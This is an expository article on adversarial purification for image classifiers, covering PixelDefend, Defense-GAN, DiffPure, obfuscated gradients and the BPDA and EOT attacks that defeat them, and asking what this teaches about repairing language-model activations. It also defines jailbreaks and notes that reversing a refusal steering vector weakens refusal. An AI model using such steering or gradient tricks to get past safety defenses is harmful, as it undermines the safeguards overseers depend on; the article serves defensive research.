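# What Image Purification Defenses Teach About Repairing Language Model Activations

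## Adversarial inputs, hidden states and generative models

Adversarial purification defends image classifiers, which assign images labels such as "cat" or "truck". Before the classifier sees an image, a generative model (one trained to produce data like its training examples) rebuilds it, which should remove whatever an attacker added. Papers on this defense have reported high robustness, but much of it has disappeared once attackers designed their attacks around the generative model, called the purifier. Researchers now apply a similar idea inside language models. Activation repair moves a suspicious internal vector back toward a region that the designers judge normal or safe while the model is running.

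### Adversarial examples and their budgets

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for ones that increased the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

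Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it by two conditions. The altered image $x'$ must be close to the original image $x$, so that $D(x, x')$ is small for some distance measure $D$. The classifier must also mislabel it, so that $c(x') \neq c^*(x)$, where $c$ is the classifier's label and $c^*$ is the true one. The second condition would mean little without the first, because an attacker could paste a truck over the cat and "truck" would then be a correct answer.

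The limit on distance is called the attacker's budget. Digital images usually store each color value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest step is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every color value by up to eight steps. In symbols, $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where the max norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single color value. Some papers round this budget to 0.031.

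*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defended classifiers, uses a budget of 8/255 per color value for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). For CIFAR-10 it also uses a budget of 0.5 in Euclidean length, written $\ell_2$. The two kinds of budget are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 color values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.7, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. The field chose these thresholds so that the true label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues note that resisting such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

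Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a weighted sum to explain why small changes to an input can greatly change a network's output. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who shifts each input by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\epsilon = 8/255$, the increase is about 96 times the average weight magnitude, although no input moves by more than about three percent of its range. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

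### Projected gradient descent and robust accuracy

An attacker who knows the network can compute which way to push each color value. The loss $L(x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on image $x$ with true label $y$, and its gradient with respect to the image gives, for every color value, the direction that makes the loss grow. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, follows that direction in small steps:

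$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, the sign function keeps only the direction of each component, and $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the budget around the original image whenever a step has left it. (The attack climbs the loss; the "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss.)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also turned this attack into a defense. In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked versions of its training images instead of the originals. For CIFAR-10, each attack started from a random point and took seven steps of size 2, changing no pixel value by more than 8. They then attacked the trained network in several ways.

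| Attack on the same CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One large gradient step | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 7 steps, computed on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, computed on a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |

The network is the same in every row, and only the attacker's effort and knowledge differ. The first four rows assume white-box access, which Athalye and colleagues define as full knowledge of the defense and of the classifier's architecture and weights. If the defense draws random numbers when it runs, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. In the last two rows the attacker has only black-box access, so they cannot look inside the target and must either query it or, as here, build the attack on a substitute network and hope that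 it transfers. A defender who had tested only against the weakest substitute would have reported a loss of about one percentage point.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic network; the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The attack finds only real failures but may miss some, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. RobustBench tightens the bound with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The benchmark excludes classifiers that make random choices when they run, including any purifier that adds random noise, because standard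 attacks do much worse against them and can overstate their robustness.

Adversarial training is still the standard baseline for other defenses. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44% at 8/255. The most robust model reached 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% on unaltered images for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, the average robust accuracy was 46.69% at 4/255. A separate cleaning step is attractive because a large share of attacks still succeed against adversarially trained models, and the training lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

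### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model starts from text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

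$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention term has gone in. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP, a small network of its own, transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector $h_\ell$ for a given token is its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. After the last layer the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

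Each layer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream, and what one layer adds remains unless a later layer removes it. An edit to the hidden state at a middle layer therefore affects every later layer and, through attention, the processing of later tokens, so a repair at a single layer, whether correct or mistaken, can change the whole answer.

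### Jailbreaks and steering vectors

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. In the formal definition given by *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, the attacker starts with a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would refuse, transforms it into a new prompt $P_j$, and collects the model's response $R$. The jailbreak succeeds if $\mathrm{Judge}(R, P_{\text{harm}})$ is true, meaning that $R$ fulfills the intent of the original prompt. The judge compares $R$ with $P_{\text{harm}}$ because the transformation may have made the request unrecognizable in $P_j$.

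Unlike an adversarial image, an adversarial prompt is not defined by its distance from an original input. The attacker may rewrite the whole request, so prompts have no natural counterpart to a limit such as "at most 8/255 per pixel". A judge also has to evaluate a piece of text, because there is no single correct label. Hidden states are vectors, so distances between them are easy to compute, but an attacker who can only type prompts controls them indirectly, by choosing tokens that the model's layers turn into hidden states.

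People who can edit the hidden states themselves have a simple tool for changing what a model does, the steering vector. It comes from subtraction. Run the model on examples of a behavior and on examples of its opposite, average the hidden states at one layer for each group, and take the difference:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{behavior}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{opposite}], \qquad \tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

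At run time, one adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden state, using a positive $\alpha$ to increase the behavior and a negative $\alpha$ to reduce it.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built such vectors from multiple-choice questions. They ran each question twice, once with the answer letter that shows the behavior and once with the other letter, so little else differed between the runs. When told that people should eat only dessert at every meal, a model steered toward sycophancy called it a great idea, and one steered away from sycophancy recommended a balanced diet. On test questions about refusal, the 13-billion-parameter model's average probability for the refusing answer rose from 0.78 to 0.86 when they added the vector and fell to 0.56 when they subtracted it. But adding the sycophancy vector to the same model slightly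 lowered its sycophancy score, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Larger multipliers also degraded the text, so the team limited $\alpha$.

Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction that works for one model, task or kind of prompt may not work for another. Steering can help attackers as well as defenders, because reversing the sign of a vector that makes a model refuse more will make it refuse less.

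### Diffusion models

Most recent purifiers for images are diffusion models, generative models that learn to remove noise. Training needs noisy images, and these are easy to make. In the formulation that Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use, time runs from 0 to 1 and the noised version of an image $x$ at time $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t)}\, \epsilon$$

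where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise of the same shape as the image. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the step size or the steering strength above; the clash is standard.) At time 0, $\alpha(t)$ equals 1 and the image is intact. As $t$ grows, $\alpha(t)$ falls toward 0, until almost nothing but noise remains.

Generation runs the process backward, which requires the score function, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$. Here $p_t$ is the probability density of images noised up to time $t$. The score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, from an unlikely image toward more likely ones nearby, and its length is the rate of that rise divided by the density. Nobody knows $p_t$ for photographs, but a network can learn the score without it. Each training step takes a training image, picks a time $t$, draws the noise $\epsilon$ and computes $x_t$. The network receives only $x_t$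 and $t$, and is trained with a squared-error loss to output $-\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}$. Many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same $x_t$, so the network minimizes its error by outputting the average of their targets, which is exactly the score. Since each target is the noise multiplied by a factor that depends only on $t$, learning the score is equivalent to learning to predict the noise.

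To produce an image, one starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and takes many small steps of length $\Delta$ back to $t = 0$:

$$x_{t-\Delta} \approx x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\Delta\, x_t + \beta(t)\Delta\, s_\theta(x_t, t) + \sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\; z$$

In this formula $s_\theta$ is the trained network, $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, and $z$ is a fresh random draw. The second term undoes the shrinking of the image in the forward process. The third term moves the image toward more probable images. The last term adds a little new noise, so two runs from the same starting point end in different images. Over many steps the result drifts into the natural region, the small part of the space of all pixel arrays where ordinary images lie. The literature often calls this region the data manifold.

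One can also add a moderate amount of noise to an existing image and run only the last part of the reverse process, instead of starting from pure noise. DiffPure, the purifier of Nie and colleagues, does this with images that may contain an attack.

### From images to hidden states

Diffusion models can be trained on hidden states as well as images, since both are lists of numbers. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained them on a billion residual stream vectors, each with 2,048 or 4,096 numbers depending on the language model. They compare their method to the use of image diffusion models to make an unrealistic picture look natural while keeping its content. Their models do the same for hidden states that steering has made unnatural. Their goal was fluent text rather than security, but a tool that returns unusual hidden states to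 normal is an obvious candidate for a defense.

Image purification and activation repair both now place a learned cleaner in front of, or inside, a model that an adversary is trying to fool. Image researchers have been attacking such cleaners for years, with a fixed limit on how much an attack can change the image and a true label to measure success against. Work on repairing hidden states is much newer and has neither. Can researchers who repair hidden states learn what to expect from the work on images?

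## How image purification works and what it claimed

An undefended classifier $g$ computes $g(x')$ on an input image $x'$. A purification defense puts a purifier $f$ in front of the classifier, so the system computes $g(f(x'))$ instead. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a purification method, gives the goal as $f(x_{\text{adv}}) \approx x$, meaning the purifier should recover the clean image from the attacked one. Because attacked images are not identified in advance, the purifier processes every image and has to leave the clean ones recognizable.

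Adversarial training changes the classifier instead. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, write its goal as choosing the classifier's weights $\phi$ to solve

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} L(g_\phi(x'), y)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{B}(x)$ contains every image within the attacker's budget. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so developers train on the attacks they have, and the classifier may remain weak against others. A purifier learns only what ordinary images look like. Its training requires no attacks and usually no labels, and the classifier stays as it was. Developers can therefore protect a classifier that is already in use, without retraining it and without predicting the attack. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, add that a single purifier could serve many applications,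 whereas adversarial training has to produce a new robust model for each.

Purification also differs from detection, although the same generative model can do both. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) detects attacks by comparing the likelihood of a new image with the likelihoods of $N$ training images. If $T$ of the training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$, and a very small value marks the image as suspicious. A detector can only flag an image, so a car that rejects its picture of a road sign still has not identified the sign. A purifier tries to recover the correct answer. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares PixelDefend to MagNet, an earlier defense with separate components for detecting attacks and repairing images.

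### The argument for purification

The case for purification has three premises:

1. Attacked images lie outside the natural region, where the classifier has seen few training examples or none.
2. The purifier moves them back into the natural region and keeps their meaning, so a cat remains a cat.
3. An attacker who knows the purifier cannot get past it.

The first two premises would be enough against an attacker who targets only the classifier. But an attacker who also knows the purifier can look for a small change that makes it output an image the classifier gets wrong. Such images exist even inside the natural region, because classifiers mislabel some ordinary photographs. Without the third premise, success against standard attacks is therefore weak evidence of white-box robustness.

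### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues tested the first premise with PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each color value of an image from the values before it, row by row. The likelihood of a whole image is the product of these predictions:

$$p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A PixelCNN trained on clean CIFAR-10 images typically assigned attacked images probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones. The images came from several attacks that changed pixel values by up to 8/255, and PixelCNN's training used no information about the attacks or the classifier.

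That separation is smaller than it sounds, because a CIFAR-10 likelihood is a product of 3,072 factors, one for each color value. Losing a hundredth of a bit per value makes the whole image about a billion times less likely. Hill and colleagues, who used a different generative model, found that attacked images were only marginally less probable than natural ones. Random noise also lowered the likelihood in the PixelCNN experiment, yet an ordinary classifier still labeled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of the clean ones. An image can therefore be improbable without fooling the classifier. The evidence supports the premise that attacks move images out of the natural region, but not the further idea that this move causes the error.

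To purify an image $X$, PixelDefend looks for the likeliest image nearby:

$$\max_{X^*} \; p(X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X^* - X\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

An exact search would take too long, and a standard gradient-based optimizer often ended with a less likely image than it started from. PixelDefend therefore works greedily, going through the color values in order. At each position, it gets PixelCNN's probabilities for all 256 possible values, given the values already purified, and picks the most likely one within $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ of the input value. For CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues set $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ to 16 steps of the color scale, twice the attacker's limit of 8. A smaller limit might leave part of the attack in place, while a much larger one would turn every image into the same most likely picture.

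PixelDefend raised an ordinary ResNet classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack at 8/255 from 0% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. The paper's headline figure of 70% also required an adversarially trained classifier and a version of PixelDefend that doesn't change images it rates as likely enough. Song and colleagues chose the likelihood threshold with the possible attacks in mind, and acknowledged that this version was no longer independent of the attack.

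All these attacks targeted the classifier alone. Song and colleagues gave three reasons why attacking the purifier and classifier together should be hard. First, when they treated the purifier as part of one long network, the gradients vanished on the way back, and the 100 attack images they generated in ten hours of computing failed to fool it. Second, gradient methods had trouble optimizing PixelCNN's likelihood. Third, because the purifier and classifier were trained separately, there was little reason to expect a change that made an image more probable to also cause a misclassification. Only the third reason bears on whether successful attacks exist. The first two are about how hard it is to find them with a particular method, and Athalye and colleagues soon used another method to reduce the 46% to 9%.

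### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the image instead of editing it. They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator $G$ learns to turn a short random vector $z$ into an image while a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. The images that the trained generator can produce stand in for the natural region. Given a possibly attacked image $x$, Defense-GAN searches for the closest of them:

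$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of several random starting vectors (ten in the main experiments). The classifier then receives $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. If no generated image comes close to $x$, the remaining distance can also indicate an attack.

Samangouei and colleagues cite a result that, under ideal training, the generator can reproduce clean images almost exactly. They only hypothesize that it will fail to reproduce an attack, because nothing like the attack was in the training data. But in their experiments, accuracy under attack began to fall after a certain number of search steps, because a closer match to the attacked image also copied some of the attack.

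The Defense-GAN paper tested its method on simple grayscale images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.3 cut one classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%, and Defense-GAN restored it to 98.8%. Across four classifiers and three white-box attacks, accuracy with the defense was between 91.6% and 98.9%.

The black-box results cast doubt on these figures. Accuracy with Defense-GAN was 88% to 94% when the attacker ran the one-step attack on a substitute classifier, and 96% to 99% under the white-box version of the attack. An attacker with full knowledge could have built the same substitute and used the same images, so the white-box attacks were weaker than they could have been. Samangouei and colleagues listed the difficulty of computing gradients through the search loop as an advantage of the method.

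### Energy functions and scores

Hill and colleagues used an energy-based model, which assigns each image a number $U(x)$ and defines its probability density as $p(x) = e^{-U(x)}/Z$. The constant $Z$ makes the total probability equal to 1. Nobody can compute $Z$ for images, but it disappears from the gradient of the log density, so the score is simply $-\nabla U(x)$. Purification repeats a small step, known as a Langevin update:

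$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k) + \tau Z_k$$

Here $\tau$ sets the step size and $Z_k$ is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step. The gradient term moves the image toward lower energy, where images are more probable, and the noise keeps it from settling at one point.

After enough updates, the image no longer depends on its starting point, so the process has removed both any attack and the original content. A cat can eventually turn into a truck. Hill and colleagues rely on the long period before that happens, when an image changes in detail but tends to stay within its class. On CIFAR-10, they found almost no robustness with up to 100 updates, and the gains leveled off by about 2,000. They chose 1,500 updates and averaged the classifier's outputs over 150 purified copies of each image.

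Hill and colleagues' tests show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Accuracy was 84.1% on clean images and 78.9% when the attack targeted only the classifier. They then used an attack designed for purifiers, which combines two techniques. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the purifier normally but computes gradients as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. Expectation Over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradients over several random runs. Under this attack accuracy fell to 54.9%, still above the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Hill and colleagues argue that successful attacks are hard to find because small changes to the input grow unpredictably over 1,500 updates, which deprives an attacker of useful gradients. The argument for PixelDefend also relied on the difficulty of the search.

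Yoon and colleagues wanted to avoid such long runs. They trained a network to estimate the score directly, by learning to remove noise from images, and then followed the score without adding noise at each step:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s_\theta(x_{t-1})$$

This needed far fewer steps, but an attack that approximated gradients through the whole procedure still succeeded. They therefore added Gaussian noise once, before the first step, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a color scale from 0 to 1. That is about eight times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The noise drowns out the attack and makes the input resemble the noisy images the network was trained on.

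An image moved along the score may stop before it reaches a probable region. *PurSAMERE* notes that the score can be zero at points that are not peaks of the density. A trained network can also output zero by mistake.

### DiffPure

DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, also adds noise and then removes it, but does both with a diffusion model, which has learned the score at every noise level. For a possibly attacked image $x_a$, the procedure is as follows:

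1. Choose a time $t^*$ between 0 and 1, which sets the amount of noise.
2. Add that noise to $x_a$ in one step.
3. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0, which gives the purified image $\hat x(0)$.
4. Pass $\hat x(0)$ to the classifier.

The reverse process uses time steps of 0.001, so with $t^* = 0.1$ each image needs about 100 runs of the diffusion network. Nie and colleagues list this slowness as one of the method's two main limitations. The other is the diffusion model's sensitivity to image colors.

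They support the method with two theorems. The first compares the distribution $p_t$ of clean images, noised up to time $t$, with the distribution $q_t$ of attacked images noised in the same way. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p_t/q_t)$ over images drawn from $p_t$, which is zero only if the distributions are the same. The theorem states that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0$$

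with equality only when $p_t = q_t$. In the proof, the rate of change turns out to be $-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)$ times the average squared difference between the two scores. As long as the distributions differ, more noise brings them closer. The same reverse process then starts from nearly the same distribution in both cases, so the denoised images should be similar too, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains.

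The theorem does not depend on $q$ describing attacked images. It applies equally if $p$ describes cats and $q$ describes trucks, so the noise that hides an attack also hides the differences between classes. The theorem also concerns whole distributions and does not guarantee anything about a particular image.

The second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. If the length of the estimated score never exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}C_s$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

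$$\|\hat x(0) - x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + C_\delta \sqrt{e^{2\gamma} - 1} + C_s\,\gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is half the integral of the noise rate $\beta$ from time 0 to $t^*$, so it grows with $t^*$. The first term is the size of the attack. The second comes from the random noise in the forward and reverse processes, and the third from the total push of the score network. The constant $C_\delta$ depends on the number of color values $d$:

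$$C_\delta = \sqrt{2d + 4\sqrt{d \log(1/\delta)} + 4\log(1/\delta)}$$

Both later terms increase with $t^*$, so the bound is smallest at $t^* = 0$, where the purifier does nothing and the whole attack remains. The theorem limits how far the purified image can be from the original, but it does not show that purification removes any of the attack.

The limit is also loose. For a CIFAR-10 image, $C_\delta$ is at least 78, while an attack at 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 1.7 on a color scale from 0 to 1. The noise term exceeds the attack term before the noise multiplier $\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}$ reaches 0.05. Researchers have to measure whether purified images end up near the clean ones.

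### How much noise to add

A small $t^*$ can leave the attack in place, and a large one can erase what the image shows. Neither theorem gives a value for $t^*$, so Nie and colleagues compared values by experiment. As $t^*$ increased, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. Raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 increased accuracy under the BPDA and EOT attack from 77.4% to 81.4% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%.

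The right amount of noise depends on the images and on the attack. The main experiments used $t^* = 0.1$ for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.15 for ImageNet at 4/255. For CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, Nie and colleagues allowed attacks of 16/255 and used 0.4 or 0.5.

The loss in clean accuracy also depends on what the classifier has to recognize, since a purifier may preserve the information needed for one task but not for another. On the face photographs, raising $t^*$ from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points for detecting eyeglasses and 2.2 points for detecting smiles.

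This dependence weakens the claim that purification assumes nothing about the attack. The diffusion model's training involves no attacks, but a defender has to assume a rough attack size to set $t^*$. Later, *MANI-Pure* (2025) adapts the noise to the image, adding more where the frequency spectrum is most vulnerable, and *NADD* (2026) amplifies the noise.

### DiffPure's reported robustness

The table gives the figures defenders reported for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with classifiers trained without adversarial training. The figure for Yoon and colleagues is the one Nie and colleagues list.

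| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 85% | 46% | Strongest of several on the classifier alone |
| Langevin updates (Hill and colleagues) | 84.1% | 54.9% | BPDA and EOT |
| Noise, then score (Yoon and colleagues) | 86.1% | 70.0% | BPDA and EOT |
| DiffPure | 89.0% | 81.4% | BPDA and EOT |
| DiffPure | 89.0% | 70.6% | AutoAttack, with gradients through the purifier |

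The last two rows describe the same defense. DiffPure lost almost eleven points of accuracy when the attacker computed gradients through the purifier instead of treating it as if it changed nothing. Computing these gradients normally requires storing every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the denoising equation and needs the same amount of memory for any number of steps. They ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and the version for randomized defenses, and reported the lower accuracy. This was a stronger test against an informed attacker than earlier purifiers had faced, though later attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy further.

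The main claim was that DiffPure outperformed adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure reached 70.64%, while the best comparable adversarially trained model without extra training data reached 65.24%. The paper gives the gain as 5.44 points, although these figures differ by 5.40. On ImageNet, the largest gain was 7.68 points, from 35.50% to 43.18%, with the DeiT-S classifier. Adversarial training has since overtaken DiffPure on CIFAR-10, where the best model in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28%.

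Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 test images because each attack on DiffPure takes a lot of computation. At that sample size, a figure near 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The sample may also have been slightly easier than the full test set, since the competing model scored 65.24% on the sample and 63.44% on the full set.

Purification had its clearest advantage across different kinds of attack. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against three attacks, using the same setting, $t^* = 0.125$, for each. They compared it with a network trained only on attacks that limit how much each pixel can change.

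| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training on per-pixel attacks | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8/255 per color value | 49.0% | 70.0% |
| Euclidean length up to 1 | 19.2% | 70.9% |
| Slight warping of the image | 4.8% | 55.0% |

The adversarially trained network did much worse against attacks it was not trained on. DiffPure was not trained on any of the three attacks, and one noise setting worked reasonably well against all of them.

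Nie and colleagues also tested DiffPure with its random reverse process replaced by a deterministic one that uses the same network and, in theory, produces the same distribution of images at every noise level. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. This drop complicates the explanation that DiffPure protects the classifier mainly by returning images to the natural region, because the deterministic version should then have worked about as well. Nie and colleagues suggest that it is easier to attack because it has much less randomness. If so, about 30 points of DiffPure's reported robustness came from random draws that the attacker could not predict. Researchers still disagree about how to test such defenses, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

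## Obfuscated gradients and attacks that account for the purifier

The third premise of the argument for purification is that an attacker who knows the purifier cannot get past it. The papers on PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and Langevin purification all defended this premise partly by noting that a useful gradient is hard to compute through the purifier. But following a gradient is only one method of finding adversarial examples. If a defense makes the gradient useless but leaves the examples in place, an attacker with a better method will find them.

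Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients when a defense's design inevitably deprives the attacker of useful gradients. Gradient masking is a broader term that also covers networks whose gradients become misleading through training.

### How a purifier spoils the gradient

With purifier $f$ and classifier $g$, the chain rule splits the attacker's gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla_x L(g(f(x)), y) = J_f(x)^\top \, \nabla_z L(g(z), y)\Big|_{z = f(x)}$$

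The second factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient at the purified image. The first contains the Jacobian $J_f$, a matrix that records how much each output color value changes when each input color value changes. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defense can make such gradients useless.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. For example, a purifier that rounds every color value to the nearest tenth has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because its output is constant between jumps. An attack that follows the gradient therefore never changes the image, even though a change of 8/255, or about 0.03, can push a value across a jump.

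A defense that makes random draws has stochastic gradients. The gradient differs on each run, so a step that raises the loss for one draw may lower it for the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations. The Jacobian of a purifier with 100 steps is a product of 100 matrices. If each step shrinks a change by a tenth, only about 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps, and if each step enlarges it by a tenth, it grows almost 14,000-fold. PixelDefend processes 3,072 color values in sequence, and DiffPure runs a network about 100 times, with fresh noise at every step.

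### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five test results that should make a researcher suspect the gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
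- A larger budget does not lead to more successful attacks.

In a sound test, more knowledge, more steps or a larger budget should never hurt the attacker. With no budget limit, the attacker could replace the cat with a truck, so accuracy should fall to zero. Defense-GAN's own results showed the second sign. The list may not cover every case, so a defense that shows none of the signs can still have bad gradients.

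### BPDA and EOT

BPDA, which Hill and colleagues used when they tested their purifier, replaces the part of the gradient that the attacker cannot use. A purifier should change an image only slightly, so $f(x) \approx x$. A function that returns its input unchanged has the identity matrix as its Jacobian, and the attacker substitutes that matrix for $J_f$:

$$\nabla_x L(g(f(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(g(z), y)\Big|_{z = f(x)}$$

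At each step, the attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and uses that gradient to update the unpurified image. This can work because, as in the rounding example, a staircase function is flat almost everywhere but rises on average as fast as a straight line, and BPDA uses the slope of that line.

The real purifier has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes against PixelDefend, the attack was completely ineffective. If the stand-in is the identity, using it for both passes means attacking the classifier as if it had no purifier. Other stand-ins can be used if they are differentiable and resemble the purifier. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong at each step, so it often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

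EOT, the other technique in that test, deals with random draws. Write $f_r$ for the purifier with random draw $r$. The attacker looks for an image that raises the loss on average over all draws, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(g(f_r(x)), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\nabla_x L(g(f_r(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(g(f_{r_i}(x)), y)$$

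The variance of this estimate is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of runs per step. Against a defense that is both random and hard to differentiate, the attacker can combine EOT and BPDA.

### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly.

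| Defense | Images | Gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
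| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 55% |

Random resizing and padding shows that judging a defense secure because an attack seems too difficult can mislead. Its designers tested attacks on a small fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on more patterns as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws.

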